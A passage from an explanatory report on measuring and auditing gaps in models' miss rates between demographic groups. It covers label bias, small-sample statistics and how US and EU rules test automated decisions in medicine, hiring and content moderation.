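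Matching on the risk score has a similar weakness. It amounts to a test of calibration, and even the bank that scored everyone by neighbourhood could pass that test.

Matching on features is also uninformative when the features reveal the group. If X-rays from A and B are easy to tell apart, the patients whose X-rays resemble B's are nearly all in B. The auditor then compares B with itself and finds no difference, so this method could not have resolved the dispute over chest X-rays.

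Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on census records from California. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another whether a low-income person had public health insurance. Matching on features such as education accounted for more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in the income task than in the insurance task. People with the same recorded features but different ethnicities seem not to have been equally likely to have public insurance, which suggests that the records lacked relevant information.

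The model also seemed to fit one small group in the income data poorly. This group, which combined Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, made up 8,910 of about 950,000 people. At the same score, its members' chances of earning more than $50,000 differed from other people's. Adding race and ethnicity to the model's features did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group may have been too small to influence a shared model. An auditor who suspects that reweighting has made a poor model look acceptable can ask the developer to train separate models as well. If a separate model or more data reduces the misses, the gap was avoidable.

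### When the records leave out cases

So far, the records have correctly shown who has the condition. Suppose instead that groups A and B each have 100 true cases, and the hospital has recorded all of those in A but only 60 in B. The model catches 90% of the recorded cases in each group and none of the unrecorded ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 60 |
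| Recorded cases the model catches | 90 | 54 |
| Unrecorded cases the model catches | None exist | 0 of 40 |
| Measured miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| True miss rate | 10% | 46% |

The model passes a test of equal miss rates, even though it misses nearly half of the people in B who have the condition. B's true miss rate is an average of two rates:

true miss rate = (share recorded × miss rate among recorded cases) + (share unrecorded × miss rate among unrecorded cases)

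If the model missed all 40 unrecorded cases in group B, the group's true miss rate would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 100%, or 46%. If it caught all 40, the true rate would be 6%. The audit would report 10% in both cases because it measures only misses among recorded cases, so its result is consistent with any true rate between 6% and 46%.

Missing records don't distort the miss rate if the hospital overlooked cases at random, because the model would catch about 90% of the unrecorded cases too. But models learn from past records, so they may miss the same cases doctors have long overlooked, as the critics in the chest X-ray dispute pointed out.

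Faulty records can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the model catches 90 of 100 true cases in both group A and group B, but B's records wrongly list another 20 healthy people as ill. If the model correctly does not flag those 20, the audit adds them to the 10 real misses and counts 30 misses among 120 recorded cases. B's measured miss rate is then 25%, although its true rate is 10%, the same as A's.

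### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known real example of a misleading label comes from a commercial tool that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs. Patients with high scores can join a programme with extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Health needs are hard to measure directly, so the tool predicts the next year's medical costs instead. It doesn't use race.

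The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the score did not predict illness equally well. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers such as transport and inflexible jobs, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because patients who receive less care cost less, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

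A patient who is very ill but receives little care resembles one of the 40 unrecorded cases in B. An auditor who defined a positive case as a patient with high costs would not count that patient as a miss. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with equal scores and did not calculate miss rates, but they estimated how the bias affected selection. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

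Whether cost is the wrong label depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs is reasonable if the aim is partly to save money. Their experiments suggest that changing the label makes a model moderately worse at identifying high-cost patients. They trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. The patients selected by the model that predicted costs were 14.1% Black and accounted for 16.5% of all costs. Those selected by the model that predicted active chronic conditions were 26.7% Black and accounted for 12.1%.

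The tool's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked at the time. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a label that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Doctors' review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

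The count of chronic conditions also comes from medical records, so a patient with undiagnosed diabetes looks healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. If doctors overlook more illness in Black patients, the true difference is larger than the count of conditions shows.

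A misleading label also makes it less reliable to address unequal misses by giving the model more information, which is a common remedy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an extra feature can improve predictions of the recorded outcome and worsen predictions of the true one. They imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If living there has little effect on crime but makes arrest more likely, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as a feature will still give that person the higher score, because the police are more likely to arrest them again.

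Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out a feature when, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with a higher rate of the recorded outcome but a lower rate of the true one, or the reverse. Applying this rule requires an assumption about the true outcome, which often can't be observed. In their study of 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate who reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice to make risk estimates as accurate as possible is therefore good only when the model predicts the right outcome.

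### People whom nobody tested

Many records contain an outcome only for people whom someone decided to test. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* describes how developers often treat untested patients as healthy, even though doctors may test some groups less than others. Court records have a similar problem, since a defendant in jail has little chance of being arrested for a new offence.

The 40 unrecorded cases in B could all be patients whose doctors never ordered a test. If the hospital lists untested patients as healthy, these 40 count as negative cases. The auditor could instead remove untested patients from the data, but the measured miss rate in B is 10% either way, so excluding people with unknown outcomes does not correct the error.

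The effect on the model's scores depends on why doctors test some people and not others. Pfohl and colleagues show that if doctors decide using only information the model also has, such as age and recorded symptoms, the best possible model trained on tested patients also gives the right risks for untested patients. The miss rate measured among tested patients may still be wrong for untested patients, who have a different mix of risks.

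The scores themselves become wrong if selection depends on the true condition in ways that the features don't capture, especially if it does so differently in each group. In one simulation, the data include 80% of the negative cases in both groups, but only 50% of the positive cases in the first group and 25% in the second. For people whose true risk is 50%, a model trained on these data would estimate a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. With a threshold of 30%, it would flag these people in the first group but not in the second, although they are equally likely to be ill. The scores would look perfectly calibrated in the selected data, so nobody could find the error from those data.

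The most direct solution is to test a random sample of the people whom the model did not flag, whether or not their doctors suspected the condition. This reveals cases that both the doctors and the model missed. It can be expensive when the condition is rare, and it isn't ethical for every test, since some are invasive.

### When people disagree about what counts as a case

The positive cases in an audit of a content classifier are the messages that annotators labelled harmful. Annotators disagree, and no test can settle whether a message is hateful in the way that a blood test can eventually show whether a patient was ill.

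Sap's earlier study of dialect found that annotators' labels contributed to false alarms about African American English. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues examined how labels vary with annotators' identities and beliefs. In two online studies, participants with more conservative politics or stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity than others did in anti-Black posts, and more in posts written in African American English.

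The choice of annotators can therefore change a classifier's measured miss rate even when its decisions stay the same. Suppose one panel labels 90 of 100 posts about Black people as toxic and another labels only 60 of them, all of which the first panel also labelled toxic. A classifier that flags exactly those 60 has a miss rate of 33% by the first panel's labels and zero by the second's. If the panels agree about posts attacking other groups, an audit can find a gap with one set of labels and none with the other.

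Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured this kind of disagreement for images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them. The researchers recruited 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, split evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, to rate how harmful each image was. Agreement among the raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

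Demographic differences explain only some of this. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the chance was 55%.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, about the number that many safety evaluations use, to see how this could affect an audit. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else judged safe. Panels of White raters judged 17 images safe that panels of other raters flagged. These disagreements cover only about 4% to 6% of the category, but they could matter in an audit where the gap between groups is only a few percentage points.

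The researchers also compared the raters with two safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and with earlier annotators who had trained in safety policy. The two classifiers and the majority of the trained annotators all judged 307 of the 450 bias images (68%) safe, compared with only 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. When the recruited raters' most common rating defined the positive cases, the classifiers and the trained annotators all had high miss rates for bias.

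These miss rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which the trained annotators had disagreed. Those annotators applied a policy, while the recruited raters gave their own opinions. Nobody recorded the trained annotators' demographics, so the study can't separate the effect of their backgrounds from that of the policy.

An auditor can partly address this by calculating the miss rates separately with each panel's labels. If a classifier misses more hate against women than against other groups with every panel's labels, disagreement between the panels does not explain the gap. If the gap appears with only one panel's labels, the developer has to decide whose judgement the classifier should follow before retraining it, because retraining it first would build in one panel's judgement.

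## Measuring the gap when cases are few

Even with perfect labels, an auditor may not be able to measure a group's miss rate precisely enough to act on it. The miss rate is the share of positive cases that the model misses, so even thousands of healthy patients or harmless messages in a test set don't make the estimate more precise.

If 1% of cases are positive and a group makes up 10% of users, only one randomly drawn case in 1,000 is a positive case from that group. Finding 200 of them takes about 200,000 cases, and someone has to determine whether each one is truly positive. Drawing cases only from the group reduces the number to 20,000. Labelling only the cases that the model flagged would take even less work, but it would reveal no misses, because every miss is among the cases the model didn't flag.

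A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured rate is. For small numbers of cases, the Wilson interval is a good choice. It contains every true rate p for which

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of positive cases. The simpler textbook interval puts the observed rate in place of p on the right-hand side, so its width is zero when the model misses nobody. If a model misses none of 10 cases, the textbook interval implies a miss rate of exactly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

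The table shows the Wilson interval for an observed miss rate of 20%. The last column assumes the same 1% base rate and 10% group.

| Positive cases in the group | Misses | 95% interval | Randomly drawn cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% | 10,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% | 50,000 |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% | 200,000 |
| 800 | 160 | 17% to 23% | 800,000 |

Fifty positive cases are enough to show a very large gap. In the report's first worked example, the model missed 20 of 50 positive cases in group B and 45 of 450 in group A. The intervals for the miss rates are 28% to 54% for B and 8% to 13% for A, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the model had missed only 8 of the 50, B's interval would run from 8% to 29%. The auditor then couldn't tell whether the model missed cases equally often in both groups or nearly three times as often in B.

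### A miss rate based on one patient

Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, tested models that predict whether a patient will attempt suicide within 90 days of a visit. They used records of 755,322 outpatient visits at UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system in Massachusetts. Only 1,141 of those visits (0.15%) came before an attempt, and they had to divide these between training and testing, and between primary care and mental health clinics. The primary-care test set included 3,698 visits by Black patients but only one Black patient who attempted suicide, and the mental health test set included twelve Black patients who did.

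In some comparisons the models' sensitivity for Black patients was zero. With a single positive case, a miss rate can only be 0% or 100%, and if the model misses it, the Wilson interval runs from 21% to 100%. Twelve cases are not much better, since a model that missed six would have an interval from 25% to 75%. The researchers still applied the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's, and described the results as unfair treatment of Black patients.

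They may be right, because the 2021 study led by Yates Coley found a large gap of the same kind, but one patient adds almost nothing to that evidence.

Collecting enough cases would require records from more than one hospital system. If Black patients attempted suicide at the average rate for primary care, finding 200 positive cases would take about 4.6 million visits, 14 times as many as UMass Memorial had. The Mental Health Research Network, which developed one of the models in the study, has data on more than 9.5 million primary-care visits from seven health systems. Pooling records can therefore provide enough cases, although pooled figures may hide differences between hospitals.

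Another solution is to test the model where the group is large. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test at a clinic and hospital service in the south-western United States, where 94% of the patients analysed were American Indian or Alaska Native. In the data used to validate one of the models, patients from these groups made up only 1.1% of visits. At the new site, that model had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts within 90 days, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.85. Deaths were much rarer, with 37 in the whole dataset. The other model's AUC for predicting deaths had an interval from 0.46 to 0.80, so its predictions could be anywhere from useless to fairly good.

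### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

When there are many groups, auditors often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The measured gap is larger than the true gap on average, even when every group's measured rate is unbiased.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases in a group, chance typically moves its measured rate up or down by about 3 percentage points. Across ten such groups, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates averages 9.2 points, although the true gap is zero. The table shows this average for different numbers of groups and cases.

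| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 points | 12.9 points | 15.5 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including ratios and average deviations. A model can therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because there are more languages. A developer who retrained the model to reduce the apparent language gap might make it less accurate for no benefit.

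The group with the highest measured miss rate probably has a lower true rate, because chance is likely to have raised the measured one. An auditor can correct for this by measuring the rate again on new cases from that group.

Larger samples help, but the number of cases needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. When the other groups' error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800. Sabadin and colleagues found that these figures hardly change between 5, 10 and 20 groups. However, each comparison needs its own sample, so an audit of ten languages and three kinds of harm would need 30 sets of 200 positive cases.

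### Testing a gap by shuffling

A permutation test estimates how large a gap chance would produce in the auditor's data. The auditor takes the positive cases from all the groups and marks each one as caught or missed. A computer then shuffles the marks, so each group keeps its number of positive cases but receives a random share of the misses. It calculates the gap between the best and worst groups and repeats the process several thousand times. The average of these gaps is what the auditor should expect if the model serves every group equally. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

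For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap between English and romanised Hindi in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Its largest gap between languages in false alarms was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so those differences may be noise.

The test's false alarm rate depends on which cases the computer shuffles. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people and a true miss rate of 20%, but A has 500 positive cases and B has only 20. The measured gap in miss rates will often reach 9 points because B's rate depends on so few cases. If the computer shuffles all 2,000 people, each shuffled group gets about 260 positive cases, and the gaps are typically only 3 or 4 points. An ordinary chance gap in the real data then looks extreme, and a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them more than 40% of the time.

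DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, warn that some open-source fairness packages used similar invalid tests. Shuffling positive cases only among themselves solves the problem in the example. DiCiccio and colleagues also recommend dividing the difference between two groups by its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. This makes the test more reliable when the groups differ in other ways and limits the risk of identifying the wrong group as worse served.

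A valid test can still miss real differences. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a permutation test almost never detected moderate differences in a model's errors, while a fluctuation test often did.

### Why the usual bootstrap fails

Many auditors would instead use a *bootstrap* to put an interval around the gap. A computer draws new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and calculates the gap in each one. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of those gaps.

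This works for many statistics but not for the gap between the best and worst groups. The highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so the interval lies above zero even when the groups are equal. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten groups, the interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

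Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the groups' rates instead, because they can calculate how much of it comes from chance. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

For a group with true miss rate m and n positive cases, the sampling variance of the observed miss rate is m(1 − m)/n. With ten groups of 100 positive cases and a true miss rate of 10% in each, each group's sampling variance is 0.0009. The observed variance between groups will average 0.0009 even though the true variance is zero, and subtracting 0.0009 corrects the estimate.

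A bootstrap adds chance variation a second time, since each new sample is a random draw from data that were already a random draw. The variance in the bootstrap samples averages about 0.0018, so subtracting 0.0009 still leaves an apparent disparity where none exists. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result, which they call a double correction. In their simulations with 100 equally served groups, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true variance, while the double-corrected ones did more than 99% of the time. When the groups really differed, the uncorrected intervals contained it 10% to 15% of the time and the double-corrected ones 93% to 95%.

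The correction changed the conclusion in a test on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true-positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, and one age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

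The variance does not identify the group that the model serves worst, so an auditor still needs each group's rate and interval.

### Cases that are not independent

All these calculations treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. But if a patient visits ten times in the 90 days before a suicide attempt, the data contain ten positive cases, and a model that misses the patient at one visit will probably miss them at the others. Haroz and colleagues had about 331,600 visits from 13,761 patients, so they resampled whole patients instead of visits.

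Test suites for hate speech have a similar problem, because many of their statements come from the same template. When Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole templates in the multilingual test of implicit hate, the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent statements. Since chance gaps shrink with the square root of the number of cases, the 140 or so statements in each language gave only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Adding more group names to the same templates would add little information.

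### When an audit finds no significant gap

A developer with very little data on group B will rarely find a statistically significant gap. If auditors fail a model only when the gap is statistically significant, they reward developers for collecting few cases from the groups where a problem is most likely.

Auditors can counter this by reporting the smallest gap their data could reliably reveal. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, use the approximation

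smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2m(1 − m)/n)

where n is the number of positive cases in the smallest group and m is a typical rate. The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 positive cases and a miss rate of about 20%, the smallest detectable gap is 22 points. An audit that found nothing would leave open the possibility that the model missed 20% of cases in one group and 40% in the other.

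Roy and colleagues tested their method on artificial records for 16 diseases. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not significant for any disease. They could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so the result didn't show that the model treated the age groups equally.

An auditor could also make the developer prove that the model is good enough. Suppose no group's miss rate may exceed 30%, and the auditor requires the whole interval to lie below that limit. A model that misses 10 of a group's 50 cases fails because its interval reaches 33%, while one that misses 40 of 200, the same rate, passes because its interval ends at 26%. This gives the developer a reason to find more cases. A supporter of equal miss rates could ask for proof that the gap is below, say, 5 percentage points, though this usually takes more data because both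 groups' rates are uncertain. For a very small group or a very rare disease, both proofs may be impossible, and someone has to decide whether withholding the model would do more harm than using it.

Very large datasets create the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a disparity exceeds a stated tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero. In its simulations with many groups, two of the methods falsely flagged too many groups at the sample sizes considered, so auditors also need to check how well this kind of test works on small groups.

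### Combinations of groups

Checking a model separately by race and by sex can miss that it fails older Black women, for example. But five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, and 200 positive cases in each would total 8,000 cases. At a base rate of 1%, finding that many requires a sample of at least 800,000 people, and far more if some combinations are rare.

In the artificial data that Roy and colleagues used, combinations of race and insurance had the largest average gap, at 70 points. The smallest combination had about three positive cases. With that few cases, the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 102 points, which is more than the maximum possible gap of 100. They reported the 70-point gap but did not claim it as a finding.

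*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit for decisions such as loan approvals. If a model turns down 30% of all applicants, it must turn down at least 6 members of a group of 10 before the difference is significant. If it turns down 90% of all applicants, a group with fewer than 35 members can't show a significant disadvantage even if the model turns down all of them. The same reasoning applies to misses, with positive cases in place of applicants.

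Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method for small groups, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the observed counts. The method gives a usable interval at any sample size, but a wide one when the group is small. Merging small groups narrows the interval but hides the differences between them. Josselyn and colleagues, for instance, combined Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients with patients of unknown race.

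Testing many groups also produces false findings. If an auditor tests 20 equally served groups at the 5% level, on average one will appear significantly different. Bissoto and colleagues compared each group with all other patients and used a Bonferroni correction. For 20 groups, this correction would lower the significance level from 5% to 0.25%. It prevents most false findings but makes real gaps harder to detect.

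### When nobody recorded people's groups

Many organizations don't know their users' race or other characteristics, so auditors sometimes guess them from names or addresses. Suppose the true miss rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Suppose also that, among people with the condition, 95% of those the auditor assigns to A belong there, and 70% of those assigned to B do. The measured miss rates are then 11.5% and 31%, a gap of 19.5 points instead of 30. If the auditor assigns one in ten of these people to B, more than 92% of the guesses are correct, but the measured gap is over a third smaller than the true one.

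*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that a similar mixing of groups shrinks disparities in another common kind of audit, even when the guesses are accurate overall. Guessing can also make disparities look larger. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that the distortion depends on whether wrong guesses are related to the outcomes the auditor measures. If addresses identify members of B mainly in segregated areas with poor clinics, and the model misses more cases there, the people assigned to B will have a higher miss rate than B as a whole.

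People who decline to give their demographic details may differ from those who provide them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends comparing any effect of missing labels with the variation that would occur anyway. In one of its examples, a figure about which group came out worst was 73%, only 15 points above the level expected by chance.

To compare miss rates, an auditor needs to know group membership only for people who have the condition. A hospital could ask a few hundred diagnosed patients, with their consent, which group they belong to, which is far easier than asking every patient. To compare false alarms, it would need a separate sample of patients without the condition.

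### AUC does not solve the problem

AUC can be very imprecise when positive cases are few, as with the suicide deaths. It compares every positive case with every negative case, which gives many pairs, but those pairs share the same few positive cases.

Unlike the overall miss rate, the overall AUC is not an average of the groups' values, because it also includes pairs from different groups.

Suppose two groups are the same size and have the same base rate. In group A, positive cases score 0.8 and negative cases 0.5. In group B, positive cases score 0.4 and negative cases 0.1. The AUC is 1 in each group. But B's positive cases score lower than A's negative cases, so a quarter of all positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order. The overall AUC is therefore 0.75, which is not an average of the two group AUCs.

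Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUCs show why. The AUC is 1 for A's positive cases against B's negative ones, and 0 for B's positive cases against A's negative ones. These AUCs become hard to read with many groups, because ten groups produce 100 values. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose one value per group, calculated from all pairs in which at least one person belongs to the group. When they applied this measure to PREVENT, a formula for predicting heart disease, it showed differences that the AUC within each group did not.

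A single value loses some information, though. In the example, it is two-thirds for both A and B because each wrongly ordered pair contains one person from each group. A reader can tell from it that the model ranks people badly across the groups, but not that it ranks B's positive cases too low.

### An audit, step by step

1. Choose the harm, the groups and the threshold before looking at the results. The harm determines the measure. Roy and colleagues would compare missed cases for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. For sepsis warnings, they would compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because too many alarms lead staff to ignore them. For predictions of death, which doctors may use when discussing treatment with families, they would check calibration, because the number itself influences the decision. The auditor should also state how large a gap would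 matter.

2. Gather enough positive cases. The auditor counts them in the smallest group and calculates the smallest detectable gap. If it is larger than the gap that matters, the choices are to collect more cases, pool data from several sites, or report that the audit can't answer the question for that group.

3. Report both errors for every group at the threshold in use, with the number of cases and a Wilson interval for each rate. A reader who sees "1 of 1 missed" will not mistake it for reliable evidence of a 100% miss rate.

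4. Test the gap. The auditor shuffles positive cases to test misses and negative cases to test false alarms, keeping each patient's visits or each template's statements together. The report should give the observed gap, the gap expected by chance and the p-value, with a correction if the auditor tested groups one by one.

5. Investigate the cause, starting with the labels and the mix of cases. Automatic diagnosis is risky here. Roy and colleagues built a tool to determine whether a gap came from the model or from wrong labels, and it was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of features to examine, it recognized none of the 48 gaps that came from the model, and its output contained no warning that anything had gone wrong.

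## What laws and audits test now

The main American and European rules on automated decisions don't require a model to miss the same share of positive cases in every group. The best-known American test compares how often people from each group get through a hiring process, whether or not they are qualified, so it doesn't measure misses.

### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below four-fifths is generally evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a benefit that 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive. The ratio is 74%, which is below 80% and so generally evidence of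 adverse impact.

Computer scientists often use this ratio to judge whether a tool complies with discrimination law, but in the Guidelines it is only a first step. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people. An employer can also defend a tool that has an adverse impact by validating it, usually by showing that it predicts job performance.

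A hiring tool can pass the four-fifths rule while rejecting a far larger share of one group's qualified applicants, the positive cases in this example, than of another's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants the tool selects | 45 | 25 |
| Unqualified applicants the tool selects | 5 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% |
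| Miss rate | 10% | 50% |

The ratio of selection rates is 0.90, well above the limit, because the 20 unqualified people selected from B raise that group's rate. Like demographic parity, the rule can fail a perfect tool if one group has fewer qualified applicants.

A less well-known part of the Guidelines comes closer to a test of errors. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, large employers and test developers should generally study "unfairness" when a procedure has an adverse impact. A procedure may be unfair if one group scores lower without doing correspondingly worse on the job. This resembles calibration more than equal opportunity, because it concerns whether the same score goes with the same job performance in each group.

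Such a study probably wouldn't happen in the example, because the tool's selection rates give no reason to start one. It would also need data on job performance, which an employer has only for the people it hired, so the data would leave out the 25 qualified applicants from B whom the tool rejected.

### New York's audits and the Stanford study

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 uses the same kind of ratio. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool needs an independent audit from the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor doesn't have to measure how many qualified applicants the tool rejects.

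These audits can miss large differences even in selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics screened them all. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

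The researchers first pooled all the applications, as an earlier analysis by pymetrics had done, and then examined each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

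The pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule for both Black and Asian applicants, although a quarter of applications from Black people went to positions that failed it. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as failing only if the difference was also statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. If the models for those positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most favoured group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people.

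Pooling results across jobs can hide such differences because opposite differences can cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a tool that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Its overall selection rates for men and women could be equal. The federal Guidelines call for records on each job, but the city's official example for Local Law 144 appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers. The researchers want auditors to test each position separately. They also cite evidence that the city's law has had little effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

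The study has no data on who would have done well in the jobs, so it can't show whether pymetrics missed more qualified applicants in some groups. Testing each position separately fixes the pooling problem but still measures selection rates rather than misses. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggests that employers measure misses by regularly advancing a small random sample of the people the tool rejected and tracking how they perform, much like testing patients whom a medical model didn't flag.

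When many employers use one vendor, the same qualified applicant can also be missed for job after job. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some of these people may have suited none of the jobs, but if one employer's model undervalues someone's abilities, a similar model at the next employer may too.

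### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers errors in more detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and many medical devices. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health. Where appropriate, a system's instructions must also describe how well it performs for specific groups. A developer could meet that duty by reporting each group's miss rate, but the Act doesn't specify this measure or limit how much it may differ between groups.

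The Act also addresses auditors' frequent lack of data on people's groups. European privacy law restricts the use of information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so comparing miss rates between women and men doesn't depend on this exception.

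*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026, while officials finish standards and guidance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the rules apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

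Hate-speech classifiers are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Digital Services Act of 2022 does require the largest online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language. This is close to the disaggregated evaluation an auditor would want, but the law doesn't specify which error to report. A platform could report, for example, the share of removals it later reversed, which reflects wrongly flagged posts but not missed ones. The official languages also exclude Arabic and Hindi, in which the larger Qwen3Guard model missed most of the implicit hate in tests by Sabadin and colleagues.

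### Medical devices

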